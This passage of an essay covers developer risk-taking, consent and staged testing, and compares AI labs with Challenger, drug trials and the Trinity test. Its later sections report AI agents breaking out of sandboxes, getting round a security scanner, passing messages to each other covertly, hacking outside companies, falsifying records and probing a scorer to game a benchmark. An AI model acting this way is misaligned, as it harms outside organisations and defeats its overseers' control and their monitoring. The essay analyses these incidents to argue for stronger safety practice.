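A simple model helps explain why sharing a danger may not be enough. Suppose a developer gains *B* if her project succeeds and loses *L* if it ends in disaster, and the chance of disaster is *p*. Her expected gain is (1 − *p*)*B* and her expected loss is *pL*. If she cares only about herself, she goes ahead when

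(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

Suppose a disaster would kill both a developer and a bystander, and each values their own life at 9. Success would bring the developer wealth and fame worth 1, so she will accept any risk of disaster below 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The bystander would gain only a slightly better product, worth 0.01, so he will accept any risk below 0.01/(0.01 + 9), or about 0.11 percent. The developer will accept about 90 times as much risk as the bystander, even though both have the same amount to lose.

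Her personal stake does make her more careful, since with nothing to lose she would accept any risk short of certain disaster. But to bring her limit down to the bystander's, her loss would have to rise to 900, a hundred times the value she places on her life, or her gain would have to fall to 0.01. A threat of punishment could add little to the loss of her life, especially if the disaster left no courts to carry it out.

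The formula also leaves out how many other people would die. Slotin had just as much to lose personally whether or not others were in the room. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) calculates that an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would have an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. But a developer thinking only of herself might reasonably ignore so small a chance of dying. Häggström gives the expected toll serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, since philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

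Most developers are less selfish than the one in the model. A developer who also cares about her children, her friends or strangers has more to lose and will set a lower limit. But the extra care then comes from her concern for other people, which she could have without being in danger herself.

A developer who shares the danger can still act only on the risk she believes in. Suppose she would accept at most a 10 percent chance of disaster. If the true chance is 20 percent but she thinks it is 1 percent, she will go ahead. Being in danger gives her a reason to check her estimate, but it does not reveal what she has missed. Valier, for example, was in danger from the jelly in his engine but did not know it was there.

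The model fits some of the cases better than others. Midgley's company stood to gain a fortune while other people bore most of the harm. Rush had money at stake and also dismissed warnings. Slotin's case is harder to explain, because he gained almost nothing by removing the spacers. He had done the test many times, and his earlier successes may have made the danger seem smaller than it was.

### A catastrophe that would include the developers

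The heads of the leading AI companies cannot plausibly claim ignorance of the danger. Häggström points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Some leaders have publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. They would presumably die in such a catastrophe, but they would gain far more than most people if AI succeeded.

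Some of those gains have little to do with money. In June 2025 Elon Musk, who had started an AI company after years of warning about the technology, said he thought the outcome would most likely be good. Even if it was not, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes him on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

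People also disagree about how bad the loss would be. The same page quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Anyone who thinks it would not be so bad sees less to lose than someone who thinks human extinction would be the worst possible outcome.

Developers can reasonably object that the model's figure of 0.01 for the bystander's gain is invented. If AI cured a fatal disease, a patient with that disease might gain more than any executive. If the typical bystander's gain were 0.5, he would accept a risk of about 5 percent, which is much closer to the developer's 10 percent.

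Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development, a number Aaronson calls his "Faust parameter," partly because he hopes AI could save humanity from other threats. Bystanders would benefit from that protection as much as developers, so someone could accept the risk for this reason and still care about other people. But the strength of the reason depends on how likely the other threats are and whether AI would reduce them, and developers can't learn either from having their own lives at stake.

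Häggström warns against applying a number like this separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2 percent chance of human extinction, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th release. A developer might accept the risk of each release without ever deciding to accept the total risk. Fermi's warning to Slotin was also about repetition, since a person can repeat a dangerous act many times before it kills him.

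Survivors of earlier accidents could learn from them. Valier's apprentice developed better safety precautions, and Los Alamos brought in remote control. Nobody would be left to make such changes after human extinction, so developers would have to become careful enough beforehand.

Employees who use a new model first may also be poor judges of some dangers. Häggström notes that a company has to give its own testers access to a model before it can evaluate it. If the model is very good at manipulating people, it might manipulate the testers too, which might make them less able to recognize the danger they share.

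### Why people might go ahead anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares have several guesses about why people would build something that the builders themselves say might kill them. They accept that the desire for money and status plays a part, but they do not think it is the main explanation for most of these people.

*If Anyone Builds It* suggests habituation as one possible reason AI developers accept a danger they share. AI researchers casually exchange estimates of the chance of doom, so a frightening number may come to feel normal. The book compares this with anesthesia, which by the 1950s killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000. The rate stayed there for more than two decades. Researchers were studying the problem throughout, but anesthetists may have grown used to a death rate that looked good by the standards of medicine. They later cut it about a hundredfold, partly through simple monitoring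 standards.

Developers may also take risks that endanger themselves because they are too optimistic. People who found companies tend to overestimate their chances of success, partly because people with more modest expectations are less likely to try. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI executives with a contractor who has never built a bridge and promises only a 20 percent chance of running into trouble. They also suspect that people who fully grasped the danger did not start AI companies, so the founders were those who could persuade themselves that things would be fine.

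They also suggest that some developers believe in the danger without feeling it. They cite a remark by someone who later started a leading AI company, that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They argue that a person who truly pictured his friends and family dying would not talk like that.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that all of this is conjecture. A developer could reply that a calm manner proves little, since surgeons discuss the risk of death calmly and still take it seriously. She could also say that people who find the arguments for doom convincing are more likely to spend their careers warning about it, and that they can get used to high estimates just as developers can. Some developers believe that a less careful company would build the technology if they did not, so they could feel the danger fully and still go ahead.

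The historical evidence for these explanations is mixed. Slotin fits habituation fairly well, because he kept removing the spacers after Daghlian's death. Midgley is a weaker example of self-delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares say he deluded himself into thinking something dangerous was safe, but his letter shows he knew lead had made him ill. He may have believed the traces in exhaust were harmless, or been protecting a profitable product.

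Häggström also calls speculation about other people's psychology fraught. He suggests some motives himself, including commercial pressure and a confident "we can handle it" culture, but stresses that explaining what developers do does not excuse it. Why a developer underestimated the risk matters less to the people exposed to it than whether anyone could have stopped her.

### Consent to a shared danger

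Someone who volunteers for a dangerous experiment can give up her own claim to protection from it, but not anyone else's. Slotin accepted the danger of his experiment, but that did not make it permissible to expose Cleary, who did not know what he was guarding. People who breathed leaded exhaust had no choice about their exposure. The passengers on *Titan* chose to go, but without an independent review they had no good way of knowing how much risk they were accepting.

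Häggström begins his argument about AI companies with an imagined taxi ride. A drawbridge is starting to rise, and the driver asks you and your two closest relatives whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, so you would refuse. The driver faces the same danger as his passengers, but he still has to ask their permission.

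Writing in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, Häggström compares Altman with the driver. He grants that an AI model may do far more good than saving five minutes. But the worst outcome would also be far worse, and nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability. The driver also asked his passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the 8 billion people he might be endangering. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty than the driver to hold back.

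OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and no global catastrophe followed. This is consistent with Häggström's argument, because a taxi driver who made the jump would also survive 99 times out of 100. But his argument depends on the risk being substantial. He judges the overall risk from AI to be well into double digits and acknowledges that others may disagree. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion would see little resemblance to the taxi driver's jump.

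Even if the risk is substantial, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto over AI, just as it would for driving. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks it would be wrong to call anything less than a veto "informed consent," because individuals could not opt out without one. Häggström therefore doubts that the medical idea of consent suits large engineering projects.

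Defenders of AI development can argue that every large technology, from cars to power plants, imposes some risk on people without their individual consent. This is a good reason not to require everyone's permission, but it does not show that a company may decide for everyone. With cars, for example, voters can remove the governments that license drivers and set speed limits.

Häggström wants a collective form of consent for AI, through elections in which the risks are a central issue and voters understand them. In 2025, he thought no such process existed. He cites polls suggesting that most people, at least in the West, would like to slow the race toward superintelligence. But people's answers to a poll may differ from the policy they would choose after hearing the arguments and the likely drawbacks.

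Public decisions can also go wrong when the people who profit control much of the information. In May 1925 the US Public Health Service held a hearing on leaded gasoline, where Henderson testified about its dangers. Companies had briefly stopped production but soon resumed it. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, executives falsely claimed there was no alternative, and industry funded sympathetic scientists to act as guardians of the evidence on lead's health effects.

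Most of the leading AI companies are American, so an American election could give their plans some democratic backing. But it could not give consent on behalf of people in India or Brazil, who would face the same catastrophe. Häggström wants regulation to begin in the United States for practical reasons, with binding international agreements soon afterward.

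## Testing in stages and learning from failure

Voters, regulators and developers all need evidence about a technology's dangers, and often the only way to get it is to use the technology and see what goes wrong. Testing in stages limits the harm this does, provided the developer takes each step only if the last one went well. Valier broke this rule on the day he died by firing his rocket engine again after a failed test.

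### How the stages work

Test pilots take a new aircraft through its range of speeds, heights and loads in small steps, which they call expanding the envelope. Before anyone flies, engineers load the wings of a test airframe on the ground, usually to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. The pilot then taxis, takes off and flies slowly near the airfield, often with the landing gear down. On later flights, the pilot goes a little faster or turns slightly harder.

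One danger the crew looks for is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear off a wing within seconds. At each new speed they shake the aircraft slightly, and engineers on the ground measure how quickly the vibration dies away. If it dies away more slowly than at the previous speed, the aircraft is approaching the speed at which it would not die away at all. The engineers use these measurements to estimate that speed without reaching it, and they compare each measurement with their prediction before they allow the next step.

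Drug companies also test in stages, which can protect many people. Suppose a drug seriously harms 1 person in 100. If a company sells it to a million people at once, the drug harms about 10,000 of them. Suppose the company instead gives it to 10 people, then 100, then 1,000, then 10,000, and stops after any stage in which the drug harms someone. The drug has a 0.99^110, or about 33 percent, chance of getting through the first two stages without harming anyone, and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of getting through the third as well. On average, it harms about four people before the company stops.

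Four conditions have to hold for the company to harm four people instead of 10,000:

- Failures are survivable. If a single injury could start an epidemic, it would not help much to begin with only ten people.
- Someone notices them in time. If the harm takes five years to appear and the stages are a month apart, the company will be selling the drug to everyone before it learns anything.
- The next stage resembles the last. A drug that is safe for healthy young volunteers may not be safe for elderly patients with weak kidneys.
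- The company obeys the rule for stopping, even when stopping is expensive and the injury might have another explanation.

### The TGN1412 trial

On March 13, 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, at a research unit in London's Northwick Park Hospital. TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases. Six men received the drug and two received a placebo. The dose looked cautious because it was 1/500 of an amount monkeys had tolerated.

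The staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart, but the reaction took around an hour to appear. By the time the first man felt ill, most or all of the others had already received the drug. All six developed a cytokine storm, in which the immune system releases too many signaling proteins, and their organs began to fail. They survived after intensive care, though one man lost toes and parts of his fingers.

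TeGenero had planned the trial in stages, with a higher dose for each new group of volunteers. But within the first group, the staff dosed the second man too soon to learn anything from the first. If they had waited a day, probably only one man would have fallen ill. The tests on monkeys were also a poor guide. Researchers later found that the drug attaches to a molecule on the human immune cells that reacted so violently, and that the same type of cell in those monkeys lacks this molecule.

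Later that year, an expert group appointed by the British government and chaired by Gordon Duff recommended that researchers testing high-risk new drugs dose one volunteer and observe the effects before dosing anyone else. It also recommended that, when choosing the starting dose, they consider the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, instead of relying only on the largest dose that animals tolerated. European regulators issued similar guidance in 2007.

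The new guidance could not ensure that a clinic would act on a warning sign. In January 2016, a volunteer in a drug trial in Rennes, France, went to the hospital one evening after several daily doses. The next morning, the clinic gave the other five men in his group another dose. The hospitalized volunteer died, and four of the other five had neurological symptoms. European regulators revised their guidance again the following year.

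### Challenger and the rule for stopping

The space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters came in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The design allowed no gas damage to the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. The shuttle had landed safely, but the joint had failed its test by the original standard.

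NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, kept flying. Their engineers ran tests and calculated that a ring could lose some material and still seal, and each joint had a second ring as a backup. More damage followed on later flights, some of the worst after a launch at 53 degrees Fahrenheit in January 1985. That summer, after another flight had damaged a backup ring too, NASA formally barred further launches until someone resolved the problem, but it then waived the bar for every flight that followed.

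On January 27, 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was below freezing. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53 degrees, the coldest they had experience with. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he and his colleagues had to prove the launch unsafe, when usually they had to prove it safe. Challenger took off at about 36 degrees. A joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

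The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called what had happened before that night the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because no disaster has yet followed. In her account, the engineers and managers did not think they were breaking rules. They examined the damage after each flight, found reasons to call it acceptable, and treated that decision as the starting point for the next one. An organization can follow its procedures and still ignore its rule for stopping, because the procedures let it change what counts as a failure. Her account fits Boisjoly less well, since he had warned his managers in writing in July 1985 that the joint could cause a catastrophe.

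The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, objected to the reasoning behind those decisions. NASA had claimed a "safety factor of three" because gas had eroded one ring only a third of the way through. Feynman compared this with a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through when a truck crosses it. Engineers designed the beam not to crack, so even if the bridge is still standing, the crack means they don't understand it.

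He also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of such a run was 0.99^24, or about 79 percent, if the engineers' estimate was right, and almost 100 percent if the managers' was. The safe flights therefore favored the managers' estimate only slightly, while the damaged rings were direct evidence of a fault. By the end of the program, NASA had lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights.

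### Releasing software and repairing it later

Software companies often release a product with faults and fix them afterward. This is reasonable for a photo app, because a crash does little harm, users complain at once, and the company can send out a fix the same day. More careful companies give a new version to perhaps 1 percent of users first and watch for problems before releasing it more widely. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update without such stages and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company then began releasing updates of that kind in stages.

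OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of increasingly capable models, watches how people use them, and applies what it learns to the next one. An early example was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest. The main argument for this approach is that a laboratory cannot foresee everything people will do with a model, or everything the model will do when they use it. If OpenAI kept its models secret until it was sure of them, the first one the public used would be much more powerful.

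That argument can justify releasing a model before anyone has good evidence that it is safe. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" about GPT-2 in its post on its approach to safety. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought OpenAI's post leaned toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Staged testing requires more than a lack of such evidence, because each step has to go well before the next one begins.

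The approach also assumes that each model is similar enough to the previous one for earlier lessons to apply. If abilities jump between models, several safe releases may be poor evidence that the next will be safe. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought OpenAI's post was strong given its assumptions but strongly disagreed with several of them.

### A model that OpenAI restricted

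A company's own staff usually use a new model before customers do, so internal use is an early stage of exposure. There are fewer users, they know the model is new, and the company can withdraw it within minutes. But the model may also have access to the company's code, passwords and other models, so it could still do a lot of damage even with few users.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal trial that went reasonably well. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. When the model ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

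In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the task's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and begun using it. In another case, the model got around a security scanner that had blocked it and openly stated that it was doing so.

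OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole task, because each step can look harmless even when the result is harmful. Staff then reran a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

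All four conditions held fairly well here. The failures were small, staff noticed them, and OpenAI stopped and then went back to the same limited stage instead of a larger one. But OpenAI alone judged the result. One action it rated low in severity was a command that timed out but would otherwise have shut down every process the model could reach on its machine. The rating may be fair, since the damage would have been confined to that machine, but NASA also took comfort from damage that had stopped short of a disaster.

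### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its staff were discovering that agents in another set of tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards it uses for customers. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

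The first signs had come in May, while some of the models were still in training. Agents found a way to leave one another notes on a shared internal server, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems around that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents then overloaded the server, which failed on July 4.

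OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The next day the agents found a new way to exchange messages and reached the internet again. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

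The main intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

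Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, announced it on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff found the connection only after a new alert on July 19. They informed Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21.

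The agents were trying to cheat on the test. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they wrongly inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

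OpenAI's clearest failure was that it stopped its tests too late and too briefly. It received warnings in May and on June 27 but continued the tests after both. When it stopped in July, it fixed particular weaknesses and started again within days. This somewhat resembles the waivers before Challenger, but NASA's managers knew about the damaged rings. At OpenAI, staff had noticed that agents meant to be separate were working together, but the leaders who could have ordered a longer stop did not understand what was happening or what it meant.

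OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It later calculated that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But such monitors need reliable records, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records it evaluated, though always on a small scale.

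Testing AI in stages poses a further difficulty that flight testing does not, because a model in training can learn from whatever the developer leaves in place. The research agents that restarted the messaging in July had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the model had increasingly rewarded it for trying to probe its surroundings. By letting the early failures continue, the company may have made the next stage more dangerous.

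OpenAI has since changed its rule for stopping. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Boisjoly thought NASA normally worked this way until the night before the launch. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether OpenAI's staff will follow the rule. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and had wide access to the agents' records, but their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. Only OpenAI has given a public account of the decision on June 27.

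### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and, within a day, found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that these cases involved six of 141,006 runs. In each case, the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left a connection open because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic.

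In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran, and then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

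Anthropic later found a fourth case, a January 2026 break-in that its first search had missed and that had gone unnoticed until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

The main failure here was in detecting the problem. It occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of the records at random would have had about a 96 percent chance of missing all six. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* notes that detection is also hard because the records of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity even when everything is going as planned. But the runs in Anthropic's cases lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so live monitoring would have had a long time to catch them. Anthropic did follow the rule for stopping by halting all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records.

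Anthropic's first explanation was also too generous. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since Claude had good reason to think the targets were part of the exercise. It later reported that its models had discounted considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

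The company had also taken some encouragement from the research model that stopped its attack by itself. But a single run can mislead a developer, much as one self-experimenter who stays healthy can mislead a doctor. When researchers reran the case from different points, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the models did harm only after stating that they were in a simulation, which this time was true, and they may behave differently on the real internet. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it, too, accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

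Much less is known about Meta. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error gave the model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites sources who said that Irregular had worked on the test. One of them said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. NPR (2026) reports that Meta would not give more details about what the model did. Containment clearly failed, but outsiders can't tell whether Meta noticed the break-in promptly or stopped when it should have, because there is no public account of when it happened or who found it.

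Google's case is similar. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a report that Google confirmed three hacks by its Gemini model during one of Irregular's tests in May. Google confirmed them after the other companies' disclosures, so at least two months after the test. Google either learned of the hacks late or waited to make them public.

Irregular says the later disclosures all concern the same problem in a single test scenario. It had invented a company name for the scenario without realizing that a real website used it, and several customers' models targeted the real site. This doesn't explain every case, because Anthropic's first three came from three different scenarios. But it suggests a weakness in relying on one outside tester, since several developers can repeat the same mistake before any of them discovers it.

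### Whether the tests did their job

A developer could reply that staged testing is meant to reveal early, limited failures. Irregular argues similarly that the problems its tests uncovered show the need for rigorous testing. OpenAI had not planned to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The companies have repaired many of the weaknesses and learned from each other. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, and without that review its own break-ins might still be unknown.

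This is a good defense of what happened at OpenAI through July 5. Until then, most of the known damage was to OpenAI's own server, and the company had learned something important about its models. If it had stayed stopped until it understood what the agents were doing, the episode would have been a success for staged testing. The defense is much weaker for the break-ins at other companies. Those may have been just as informative, but the other companies never agreed to be part of the test.

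The harm was limited by what the models were trying to do, as well as by the size of the stage. A drug trial with ten volunteers can directly injure at most ten people, but a sandbox with a hidden path to the internet has no such limit, and the harm depends on what the model tries to do. OpenAI's agents were looking for clues about a scorer, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued anything beyond their assigned tasks. Models with similar abilities but a more destructive goal could have done far more damage from the same starting point.

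AI tests of this kind also reverse the usual order of protection. Flight-test crews take the most precautions on the first flights, while OpenAI and Anthropic both ran their early tests with fewer safeguards than they use for customers, so that they could measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public product could cut a model's tendency to attack its infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Testing without these protections is useful because someone might steal a model or find a way around them, but it leaves developers relying almost entirely on the sandbox to contain the model.

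Stricter isolation can make a test less informative. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet and a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. Some improvements would barely reduce realism, though. Anthropic says it could have checked every connection before starting, watched the runs as they happened, and stated in its instructions which systems were off limits.

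The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued in a letter about Meta's incident that the country could not wait for a more serious failure before setting federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure. Disclosure matters especially for staged testing, because companies can learn from a rival's failure only if they hear about it. Drug trials and aviation have regulators who can require reports after an accident. In these AI cases, the companies largely decided how much to reveal, which is why the public knows much more about OpenAI and Anthropic than about Meta and Google.

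OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said that its models were reaching abilities that could allow a real loss of control. If so, the condition that failures be survivable may not hold for much longer. A developer can learn from a break-in that another company detects and cleans up, but it cannot find out by experiment whether a model would permanently escape human control. Before each test, it therefore needs another way to show that people could recover from the worst possible result.

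## Calculating the worst case before an experiment

Physicists have more than once had to decide whether to run an experiment that might, in theory, destroy the Earth. They could not learn from a first failure, so they tried to show by calculation that the disaster would not happen. The best-known cases are the Trinity test of the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the particle colliders that started up in 2000 and 2008.

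### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller was also interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Fusion requires extremely high temperatures, and he hoped the heat of a fission bomb could ignite a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

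Teller then asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause another, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that the question caused "great excitement." Bethe worked on it and found ignition "incredibly unlikely."

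Oppenheimer, meanwhile, took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was vacationing at a lake in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Compton later recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer that they needed more experiments. The meeting almost certainly took place in 1942, although the magazine Nautilus dates it to July 1943. *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion* (Chadwick and Reed, 2024) describes a letter from September 1942 in which Compton was already discussing the Berkeley group's results.

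A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, and fusion would have to do the same to spread through air. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed. When two nuclei fuse, they can form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which fly apart and heat the nuclei and electrons around them. But fast electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them, and air is transparent to X-rays, so this energy escapes. Wiescher and Langanke contrast this with the inside of a star, where matter is opaque and radiation can take millions of years to get out.

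Konopinski, Teller and a colleague, Cloyd Marvin, compared the two rates in a secret report. They called the ratio the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost to radiation ÷ energy produced by fusion

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) calculated a safety factor, the rate at which hot air would lose energy divided by the rate at which fusion would produce it. If the factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. Where the physics was uncertain, the paper deliberately overestimated the danger. For example, it assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough to overcome their repulsion, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most productive one. Even with these assumptions, the factor's lowest value was about 1.6, at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees.

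The three men called the margin of 1.6 disquieting, but a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times less than the dangerous temperature. It would also have to heat a great deal of air at once, because the alpha particles would travel about 57 meters before giving up their energy, and much of that energy would escape from a smaller fireball. Heating a sphere of that radius to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. The report put the usable share at 1 percent at most. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of roughly 100 million.

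This safety factor was much better founded than the one NASA claimed for its damaged O-rings, because the physicists had a theory of what would happen and used assumptions more pessimistic than what they believed.

### What they knew before Trinity

The report is dated August 14, 1946, thirteen months after the test, so it can't be why the physicists went ahead. But they had done earlier work. Bethe made a calculation in 1942, and Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, which historians know only from references to it. The project's official history, which David Hawkins completed in 1947, describes a calculation from the project's early years. According to this calculation, at about 35 billion degrees the reaction would fall short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was about 100 times the one at which the physicists expected deuterium to start burning,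 and even further above the temperature of a fission bomb.

Teller's October 1945 letter to Enrico Fermi also implies that they had reached a conclusion before the test. He told Fermi there was "not the remotest possibility" that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He thought the risk had been greater at Trinity, because their conclusions then had depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts." Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the earlier risk look larger.

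The participants also disagreed about how sure they had been. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain at Trinity and worried only that the bomb would fizzle. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so ignition "could not be deemed impossible." The lack of a measurement mattered less because the physicists had used roughly the highest value that theory allowed. A measurement could weaken their conclusion only if the theory was wrong.

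But the theory could have been wrong, or they could have left something out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended their report by admitting a "distant possibility" that the air would burn in some less simple way. They thought further work was highly desirable because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, had raised a similar concern in March 1946, before a planned underwater test. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen so far into new territory.

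Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) describes the question of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere as largely closed until the 1970s, but Wiescher and Langanke report that it remained a concern throughout the weapons tests. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure fusion between nitrogen nuclei and between oxygen nuclei. For security reasons, nobody directly told the young scientists who ran it what the results were for. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

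In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked how different the Earth would have to be for a bomb to ignite it. They found that the oceans would need about 20 times as much deuterium as they contain, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever tested yielded about 50 megatons. Asking the question this way is useful for other dangers too, because it shows how wrong the experts would have to be before disaster could follow.

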